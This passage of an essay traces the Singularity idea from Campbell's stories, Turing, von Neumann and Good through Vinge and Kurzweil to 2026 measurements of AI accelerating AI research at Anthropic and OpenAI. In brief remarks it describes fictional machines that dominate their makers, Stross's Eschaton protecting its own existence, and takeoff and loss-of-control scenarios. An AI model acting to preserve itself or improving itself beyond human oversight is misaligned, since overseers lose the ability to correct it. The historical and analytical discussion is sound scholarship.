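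F-1 listens to a human physicist's hunch about hydrogen, which strict logic could not have reached. It then builds F-2, wrecking its own generators in the process. F-2 says F-1 is not worth repairing because "my type is better", dissolves it, and promptly makes another machine to rule the rest.

Campbell described machines designing better machines, at increasing speed, 27 years before Good published his first account of the resulting intelligence explosion. Campbell also gave a reason for it through his physicist, who points out that a machine can change itself overnight while people need thousands of years. He did not make Good's more general argument that a machine better than people at everything intellectual must also be better at designing machines, and his best machines still depended on a human hunch.

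Campbell returned to the subject in "Twilight" (1934), where a time traveller finds perfect machines serving people who have lost their curiosity. Before leaving, he orders the machines to build one that is curious. In both stories, machines continue what people began, as they do in Butler, but Campbell could have arrived at that idea without reading Butler.

### Turing, von Neumann and the word "singularity"

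Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, acknowledged his debt to Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. They would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect them to take control in the way described in *Erewhon*. Turing took this outcome from Butler's novel but proposed a different mechanism, in which machines improved by learning and conversation rather than because people kept redesigning them.

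The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann was meanwhile working out when a machine could build something more complicated than itself. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, quotes von Neumann's 1949 lectures in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Ordinarily a factory is more complicated than its products, so a line of machines making machines should get simpler with each generation. Von Neumann believed that this held only below a "critical size". Above it, each machine could produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities" than itself, and the process could become explosive. He was talking about complexity, not intelligence, but this is half of Good's idea, and he reached it through mathematics without any visible help from fiction.

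Von Neumann is also the reputed source of the word "singularity". In the 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress made it look as if history was nearing "some essential singularity", after which people could no longer live as they do now.

In mathematics, a function behaves more erratically near an *essential singularity* than near a point where it simply goes to infinity. The function *e*^(1/*z*) has an essential singularity at *z* = 0. Its value is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, at *z* = 0.1, but only about 0.00005 at *z* = −0.1. If *z* can also be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close *z* stays to the singularity. Used strictly, the term would mean that history was approaching a point where it could go almost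 anywhere, which is closer to the prediction barrier than to infinite speed.

Probably no one can establish how strictly von Neumann meant "singularity", or even that he chose the word. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not put the sentence in quotation marks, though he did for von Neumann's remark just before it. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from the same branch of mathematics, so the metaphor may be Ulam's own. Shortly before the memoir went to the editors, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste, though there was still time to change it.

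Von Neumann was also not the first to claim that history was speeding up towards a limit. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams proposed that the length of each era of thought, in years, is about the square root of the length of the one before. He thought the mechanical era had lasted 300 years and ended in 1900. The electrical era would then last about 17 years and its successor about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams borrowed his model from physics, not fiction, and his date shows that a formula is of little use without a reason to expect history to follow it.

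### Good's three versions

Good first set out the idea of an intelligence explosion fully in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He returned to it in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a collection of scientists' speculations. People usually quote the version in his 1965 paper.

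| Version | How the explosion starts | When the machine arrives | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 lecture | People put a $100 million machine to work designing a better one | About 1972 to 1988 | Not mentioned |
| 1962 essay | People educate a machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger, more economical design | 1978 | Not mentioned |
| 1965 paper | The machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines | Probably before 2001 | Two remarks and one story |

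Good said in the lecture that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He expected the change to be quick, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size", and then there would soon be a great many excellent ones. He welcomed work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

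In the 1962 essay, he wrote that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's for many times the money, and a baby Newton for only slightly more. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, the hope of an "explosive" development of science, meaning one far faster than any before it, would rest on specially bred human geniuses. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

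The 1965 paper turned these proposals into a deduction. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine or how much better its designs would be. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the price.

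#### What Good took from others

Good's 1965 paper supported the idea of an intelligence explosion by citing three earlier works, all his own. The oldest was a book review from 1951, the year of Turing's talk. Turing probably influenced him, since the two had worked together on German codes during the war, and Good opened his 1962 essay with Turing's 1950 article on thinking machines. That article compared minds to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance caused by each neutron dies away, but above the critical size it keeps growing. Turing asked whether machines might have a critical size too. Good and von Neumann used the same phrase, but von Neumann's 1949 lectures were not in print when Good spoke at IBM. The most likely common source is the physics of the atomic bomb.

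Science fiction's influence on Good is partly documented. He commented in the 1965 paper that the point seldom came up outside science fiction, so he knew of stories that made it. A page later he wrote that his remarks deserved "emphasis outside of science fiction". He also mentioned an unnamed story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears losing its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. He had given both the objection and the answer in the 1962 essay, without mentioning a story. The unnamed story cannot be "The Last Evolution", because F-1 does design a better machine.

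Good had read science fiction about machines designing their successors, and he took at least one objection seriously enough to answer it twice. He never said that he got the idea of an intelligence explosion from a story. His wording in 1965 suggests that he found the same point in fiction and approved of it, but he could also have read it there first and forgotten.

When Vinge quoted Good in 1993, he left out the remark about science fiction. The quotation stops just before it, continues after an ellipsis, and ends with Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century. The ellipsis covers about 45 pages, because the forecast comes from the paper's conclusions. Vinge was not hiding the link to science fiction, since he brought up its writers two paragraphs later. But the omission changes the apparent order of events. Vinge's essay presents von Neumann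 in the 1950s, Good in the 1960s and then the novelists, although Good himself had said that the novelists were ahead of nearly everyone else.

#### What others took from Good

Good also hinted at the prediction barrier. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz generalized this, saying that a merely intelligent person was unlikely ever to predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device. He introduced the claim with Good's opening sentence about the survival of man, almost word for word, which shows that he was borrowing from Good. An academic author had therefore published a version of the barrier nine years before Vinge, based on a source in the technical literature.

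Some of Good's speculations closely resemble later fiction. In 1962 he imagined that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to join together. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American and Soviet defence computers link up and take control of the world. Jones may have read Good's essay, but he could also have got the idea from Cold War headlines.

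The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem started from accelerating change and came to greater-than-human intelligence as a way to keep it going. In his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he argued that science could not keep growing exponentially by adding scientists, because it would run out of people. Researchers would have to hand much of their thinking to machines. He discussed an "intelligence amplifier", an idea he took from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Good finished revising his paper the same year, but the two men probably worked independently. Vinge didn't list Lem among his sources, and no English translation of the *Summa* appeared until 2013.

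### How a problem of craft became a claim about history

Vinge met the barrier as a young writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose mind scientists have linked to a computer. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human with the same advantage. In a 1987 collection of his stories, Vinge said that he never wrote it, but that he had once tried something similar and sent it to Campbell, then the editor of *Analog*. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. The evidence for this exchange is Vinge's own recollection about twenty years later, which differs slightly from the common account that Campbell rejected the sequel itself.

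Novelists can write about people cleverer than themselves by imitating a quicker or better-informed mind. A detective can solve in a minute a puzzle that took the author a month to devise, and the author knows the murderer from the start. These tricks do not help with the kind of mind Campbell's objection concerns, which has thoughts the author could not reach in any amount of time. Campbell had avoided the difficulty in 1932 by describing what F-1 and F-2 built and giving them very little to say.

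Vinge said in *Locus* magazine in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him that once machines reached human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his short article in the January 1983 issue of the popular science magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The article is the earliest example of the term in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

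In *Omni*, Vinge compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, a different image from the one in Ulam's memoir. He told *Locus* that he looked for precursors when he wrote the 1993 essay, which suggests that he found the passage about von Neumann after choosing the name. He thought von Neumann's idea was not quite the same as his own, because von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, while Vinge saw the fundamental cause as the creation of something smarter than people.

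Vinge also wrote in *Omni* that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers". He said that a writer who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back and keep the world intelligible. This plotting advice appears beside his statement that human history itself will pass "far beyond our understanding", which extends the problem from what a novelist could portray to what anyone could know.

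Campbell was right that no human author can write the thoughts of a mind that can think what no human can. This does not mean that nobody can say anything true about the world of the story, because a forecaster may need only one probability, while a novelist has to supply motives, conversation and a sequence of events.

A writer's difficulty in portraying superhuman minds is also not evidence that they are coming, since Vinge would have had the same trouble with a story about an angel. He was confident that superhuman minds would arrive soon because computer hardware was improving, so his claim about history combined a problem in writing fiction with an engineering forecast.

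In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters who missed the Singularity while in suspended animation disagree about whether humanity died or became something greater, and Vinge never settles the matter. Those who entered suspended animation last have by far the best machines, so the reader can see how fast technology was changing just before everyone disappeared. This let Vinge write about accelerating change and the barrier without describing a superhuman mind.

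In March 1993 Vinge presented the argument at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly different version appeared that winter in the *Whole Earth Review*, so the argument reached engineers and general readers in the same year. Nine of the thirty entries in the paper's source list are works of fiction, two of them his own. He cited three stories and his *Omni* article for the spread of the idea after 1960, including a story the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under a pen name. Vinge also remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would wish their superiors to treat them, but he couldn't find where Good had written it. He evidently knew something of Good's thinking early on, though perhaps not the paper about the intelligence explosion.

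In the essay, Vinge treated writers' troubles as a sign to watch for as the Singularity approached. He expected other creative people to face the same dilemma, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to be spectacular once ordinary technology could produce any visible effect. Ideas that had once taken decades to spread now seemed to him to take about eighteen months. He fairly warned that this might only mean he was losing his imagination with age. Such impressions could have shown that the Singularity was fashionable among writers, but they were weak evidence that it was near.

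### How later novelists handled it

Vinge's own solution was to change the laws of nature. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the greatest intelligence possible depends on location in the galaxy. Superhuman minds exist only in the outermost region, so people can have adventures closer in that readers can understand. Vinge invented this rule to get around a conclusion he believed, not to forecast the future.

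Lem had done what Campbell said was impossible and let a superhuman machine speak. *Golem XIV*, which he published in parts between 1973 and 1981, consists largely of lectures by a military computer that has lost interest in war. Lem made this plausible by having the computer simplify its thoughts for a human audience and eventually stop talking to people altogether. This explains why the reader sees only as much of a superhuman mind as an unusually clever human could have written.

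The British novelist Charles Stross tried two ways of writing about the Singularity. In *Accelerando* (2005), machines take the solar system apart and rebuild it as a vast computer, while characters who remain recognisably human watch from outside. In *Singularity Sky* (2003), the Singularity happened long before the story begins. The superhuman AI responsible, the Eschaton, has scattered much of humanity among the stars and forbids time travel that could undo its own existence. The reader learns very little about how the Eschaton thinks, but its clear goal of protecting its existence makes its behaviour predictable enough for a plot.

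Other novelists kept a hero with roughly human abilities in a posthuman world or disputed the idea of the Singularity. A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996) insists that people will learn to control the Singularity as they once learned to control fire. Some science-fiction writers also mocked the idea, which their genre had helped to spread. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), another MacLeod character calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief among some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

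### Fiction, mathematics or both

The idea of accelerating change began outside fiction. Butler's letter came close in 1863, but he only compared the speed of machines' development with that of living things and did not say that the machines' pace kept rising. The historian Adams made that claim, and the mathematicians von Neumann and Ulam supplied the word "singularity". Fiction helped to confuse accelerating change with the other meanings of the Singularity. In a story by Marc Stiegler that *Analog* published in 1989, a character credits the Singularity to Vinge but explains it as the time when change becomes too fast for people to keep up. The explanation leaves out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the idea.

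The idea of an intelligence explosion came from both fiction and technical work. In 1932, before computers existed, Campbell published a story in which machines design better machines. Von Neumann and Good added a threshold above which the process could grow and a general reason to expect it, both of which the story lacked. Good admitted that science fiction had already made the point, but there is no proof that he learned it there.

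The prediction barrier arose twice in fiction. Butler gave the idea to an imaginary philosopher in 1872, and Vinge reached it again through a story he could not write. Good and Lukasiewicz also arrived at it by thinking about ultraintelligent machines, so it could have been found without fiction. But the popular version, with its opaque wall across the future, came from Vinge's description of the limits of his own work as a novelist.

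## How computer scientists took up the idea or rejected it

Vinge's "opaque wall" described a problem for novelists, and computer scientists found little use for the idea. They asked how much computing power a mind requires and when engineers could supply it.

### From superhuman minds to curves

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. His 1985 paper on the time scale of AI lists milestones ending with machines many times as capable as the whole computer science community. He used a simple model of how research effort speeds up computers to derive his "infinity point", at which machines that keep doubling their own speed become infinitely fast.

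In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. He started with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated that matching a retina would take about a billion calculations per second. He treated the brain as equivalent to roughly 10,000 retinas, or ten trillion calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. A Japanese machine was running more than three times as fast in 2002. When Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that the hardware still seemed to be on track, the fastest computers had passed a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec had been right about the hardware, but it was not enough to make any of these computers able to do what a person can.

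Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from minds to exponential trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that people misjudge the future because an exponential trend looks flat in its early stages. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the Singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He set the date at 2045 by comparing projected computing power with that of all human brains. He estimated that one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that humanity's roughly 10¹⁰ brains together perform 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That spending would buy 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the total for all human brains.

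This calculation yields an amount of computing power, not the date when a machine first becomes more intelligent than people. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, sixteen years before his Singularity. Vinge defined the Singularity as the creation of a greater intelligence, so his 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are dates for different events.

Kurzweil's version became the familiar one. Markoff (2016) wrote in *The New York Times* that the notion of the Singularity "is predicated on Moore's Law", though Good's argument does not depend on any trend in computer chips. Vinge had used the hardware trend to estimate his own dates, but he did not trust it much. Vinge (2005) advised the audience at a computing conference, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated."

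### The institute, the Summits and DeepMind

Yudkowsky returned to the idea of superhuman minds, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that at first aimed to build one as soon as possible. He later concluded that a superhuman machine with badly chosen goals could kill everyone, and the institute began a research programme on how to give such a machine good goals. Good had mentioned the problem of control only in a single proviso.

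From 2006 to 2012 the institute organised the Singularity Summits, where enthusiasts and sceptics both spoke. At the 2007 Summit, Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its vast network of computers, and Norvig said it had not.

The Summits also helped DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, find money. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco while they were starting the company, when few investors would consider one that aimed at human-level AI. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, had helped pay for the Summits, and Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to him. Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021) describes how Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess and returned the next day to make his pitch. Thiel's firm became one of DeepMind's first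 investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

### What the engineers objected to

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a worldwide society of electrical engineers, devoted much of its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette credited Vinge's 1993 essay with launching the modern movement. He mainly attacked Kurzweil's promise that some people alive today would escape death, partly by copying their minds into computers. Zorpette noticed that the enthusiasts expected the necessary advances just in time to save themselves. That is a good reason to check their dates, but it is no objection to Good's argument, because Good's argument doesn't promise immortality.

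Zorpette also thought a conscious machine was central to every version of the idea, but Good's version needs only a machine that is very good at designing machines, conscious or not.

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science writer John Horgan (2008) expected supercomputers to surpass the brain's processing speed within a decade. He reasoned that if a brain has a quadrillion synapses and each handles ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. A supercomputer passed that figure in 2011. Horgan objected instead that neuroscientists did not know the code in which the brain stores thoughts and memories. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain, but not to building an intelligent machine in some other way. The language models of the 2020s, for example, learned from text without anyone having deciphered the brain's code.

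The physicist Richard Jones criticised the microscopic robots that Kurzweil expected to repair bodies and scan brains. He argued that heat constantly jostles anything that small and surfaces stick together, so shrunken versions of ordinary gears and levers would work badly. Nanowerk's summary of the issue described the robots as violating the laws of physics, which is too strong, because every living cell contains tiny working machines. If Jones is right, one of Kurzweil's routes to the Singularity is much harder than it looked, though an intelligence explosion in software would not need the robots.

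Gordon Moore, whose trend had done so much to support the idea, told the magazine that he was a sceptic but did not know why. He did suggest that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands, and he could not see machines closing the whole gap. Robots in 2026 are still far worse than people at handling objects, so he has been right about that part. But much of the work of designing better AI happens on computers and needs no hands.

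Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, had a better argument. He said that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, and that exponential growth consumes resources, which always run out. He expected machines more intelligent than people, possibly soon, but no runaway growth. One reply is that a computer, unlike a brain, can pass everything it has learned to a million copies, so each machine need not repeat the training. His point about resources implies that growth must stop, but not that it will stop near the human level.

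Brooks thought the Singularity would be "a period, not an event", and strongly suspected that human-like AI would not arrive before 2030. He said such AI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought reaching these abilities might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, computers have the language and arguably the object recognition, but no robot has the dexterity.

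Vinge (2008) answered the critics in the same issue with *Signs of the Singularity*. He agreed with one of them, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, that extrapolating trends produces embarrassing forecasts, and admitted that the idea might fail if thinking was not computation. Otherwise he relied on Hanson's image of the tasks only people can do as a continent that had shrunk to an archipelago, and asked whether any of the remaining tasks was safe from machines. This question is useful because people can check it task by task without agreeing on what intelligence is. Vinge also stood by his 2030 limit, barring catastrophes.

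In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, convened a panel of researchers at Asilomar in California. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had commissioned the panel's study. The interim report recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It also called for more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and suggested explaining to the public why researchers were not worried. The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it is short and gives few of the panel's reasons, so it is weak evidence that they were right.

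### Would better machines keep getting better?

Chalmers gave the sceptics a more precise argument to attack. He presented his analysis at the 2009 Summit in New York and published it the next year. It divides the argument into three steps: people will build human-level AI, this will lead to AI above the human level, and that will lead to AI far above it. The last step depends on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, decades for the second and years for the third. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still think the dates Vinge and Kurzweil predicted were centuries too early.

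In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, multiplies the probabilities of three events, each of which requires the one before. If an enthusiast gives each step a probability of 80 per cent and a sceptic gives each 40 per cent, the enthusiast ends with 51 per cent and the sceptic with 6, so a twofold difference at each step becomes an eightfold difference in the result.

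Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the first step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but did not expect it by 2045. They argued that faster hardware was not enough because the software would require a deep understanding of human cognition. In their view, progress in understanding natural systems slows instead of accelerating, because each advance requires more specialised knowledge than the last. They called this effect the *complexity brake*.

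Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. Three billion pairs of DNA letters at two bits each come to about 750 million bytes, and he thought removing the repetition would leave about 50 million. The genome's size is a poor measure of how hard the brain is to understand, because a short program can produce very complicated behaviour, and a genome builds a brain only with the help of a living cell, a body and years of experience.

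Progress in AI since then counts against Allen and Greaves's argument, but not for the reason Kurzweil gave. AI researchers avoided the brake they described by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, without first working out how people think. But the brake may still apply to AI research itself, if each improvement in training methods is harder to find than the last.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh questioned whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all, rather than when. He pointed out that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, so a clever machine need not be good at making cleverer ones. He also doubted that each improvement would be as large as the last. If each were only half as large, the process would die out. This contradicts Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but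 neither Walsh nor Chalmers had measurements that could settle the disagreement.

Walsh's argument from computational complexity is weaker. Some problems take twice as many steps for each added item, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. But people face the same limits and manage with approximate answers. A machine could be far better than people at designing AI even if it didn't solve such problems exactly.

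### Vinge's plans for its failure

Vinge worked harder than many of his critics to imagine how the Singularity might not happen. He advised planners to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. In the 2005 talk he imagined a world in which computers stop working, perhaps after an electromagnetic attack, since almost everything now depends on similar chips. In another, "Legacy Software Forever", hardware progress levels off and programmers spend their careers working through old code.

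Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, developed this into a scenario called the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never learn to use more powerful hardware and ever larger projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips then falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends before chips reach a physical limit. In the scenario's 2040, elderly enthusiasts in care homes ask where the Singularity is.

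For the longer term, Vinge imagined a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a peaceful golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age. As a precaution, he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space, but he opposed any big human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

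The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in a commentary quoted by Edge, dismissed the Singularity because "All the symptoms are absent", and remarked that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. The novelists did not all agree with Vinge, and Sterling's dismissal was blunter than that of many engineers. Symptoms are a sensible test, but people can look for them too early. By 2026 the Age of Failed Dreams looked much less likely than it had in 2007, because programmers had found a use for more powerful hardware.

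Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a *soft takeoff*, which lasts years and may have no clear beginning, from a *hard takeoff*, which might take less than 100 hours. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one. Three years later, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible because malicious programs such as the Slammer worm had spread very rapidly and because early humans had changed things far faster than other animals could. The worm is a poor precedent, because it copied itself in minutes but did not improve.

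### Measuring the speed-up

In June 2025, fifteen months after Vinge died, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used Vinge's word in the title of an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, and wrote that "the takeoff has started". He described scientists' use of AI to do AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. AI's results in mathematics have borne out the first prediction.

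Altman kept the intelligence explosion and accelerating change but largely dropped the prediction barrier. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the change would feel smooth to those living through it. He offered no measurements, and he runs a company that sells AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported measurements in November 2026, after eleven weeks of work inside the company that included about fifteen staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous nineteen months (95 per cent confidence interval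 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

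#### Was AI the cause?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public version of the index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI research assistants then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, credited human research for the earlier leap made by its model Mythos Preview. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit by October 2026 are redacted, so readers cannot weigh them against this objection.

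OpenAI's figures avoid the problem because they concern an earlier stage of training. A language model first learns to predict text, during *pretraining*, then learns to reason and follow instructions. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in the hope that developers would use them to set shared safety standards.

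In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Denain and a METR colleague fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

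*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for this too, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. A burst from saved-up ideas should fade once they are used, whereas gains from AI help should continue, so another year of data would help show which explanation is right.

Perplexity also fails to measure a good deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from later training. The measures also differ for 2026, when the capability indexes show no such break in OpenAI's progress. METR researchers suggested in December that some models make better use of long answers than others, which might explain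 the discrepancy, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

#### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because progress comes from both computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still adds one, methods must add three, or three times as much as before, to raise the total from two to four. The factor is smaller if methods contributed more than computing power to begin with, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.

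Better methods require both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's best guess is that it takes about ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times as much.

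The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has modelled how work other than coding can become a bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time goes on tasks that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding can only double the amount of finished research. A tenfold gain would require AI to help with nearly everything researchers do.

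#### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold for this kind of acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In May, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic's earlier risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

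With so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

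#### Which Singularity do the measurements concern?

The measurements bear most directly on the intelligence explosion. If METR is right about the cause, AI is already speeding up the work of making better AI, which is the first step in the process Good described, though people still direct the research. But an explosion would need repeated speed-ups, each caused by the AI that the last one produced. Nostalgebraist describes the record of both companies as a straight line with one bend, which is how a graph looks when the pace doubles once and then stays constant. Cotra thinks an explosion could happen very quickly, but her reasoning also contains a brake much like Allen and Greaves's, since AI has to give more and more help just to keep progress at its new pace.

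The figures are evidence about one technology over a year or so, while Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change covers technology in general over centuries. They are not evidence for or against the prediction barrier, because they predate the event that is supposed to create it.

Practitioners now treat self-improving AI as something to manage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In 2009, the panel at Asilomar had wanted to explain to the public why such developments were unlikely.

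### What persuaded the practitioners

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he could not remember when he first became aware of the Singularity, and called it "a progressive awakening". He had studied technological trends for decades, at first so that his inventions would suit the world they came out in, and by his account those trends convinced him of the Singularity. He also credits the Tom Swift Jr. adventures, which he began reading at about eight, with encouraging him to be an inventor and teaching him that the right idea can overcome almost any problem.

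Moravec likewise argued from estimates of computing power. He published an early version of his argument in 1979 as a factual article in *Analog*, which also ran fiction and had printed Vinge's story about the chimpanzee. Legg said in a 2023 interview that he had formed his expectations in about 2001, after an earlier book by Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially.

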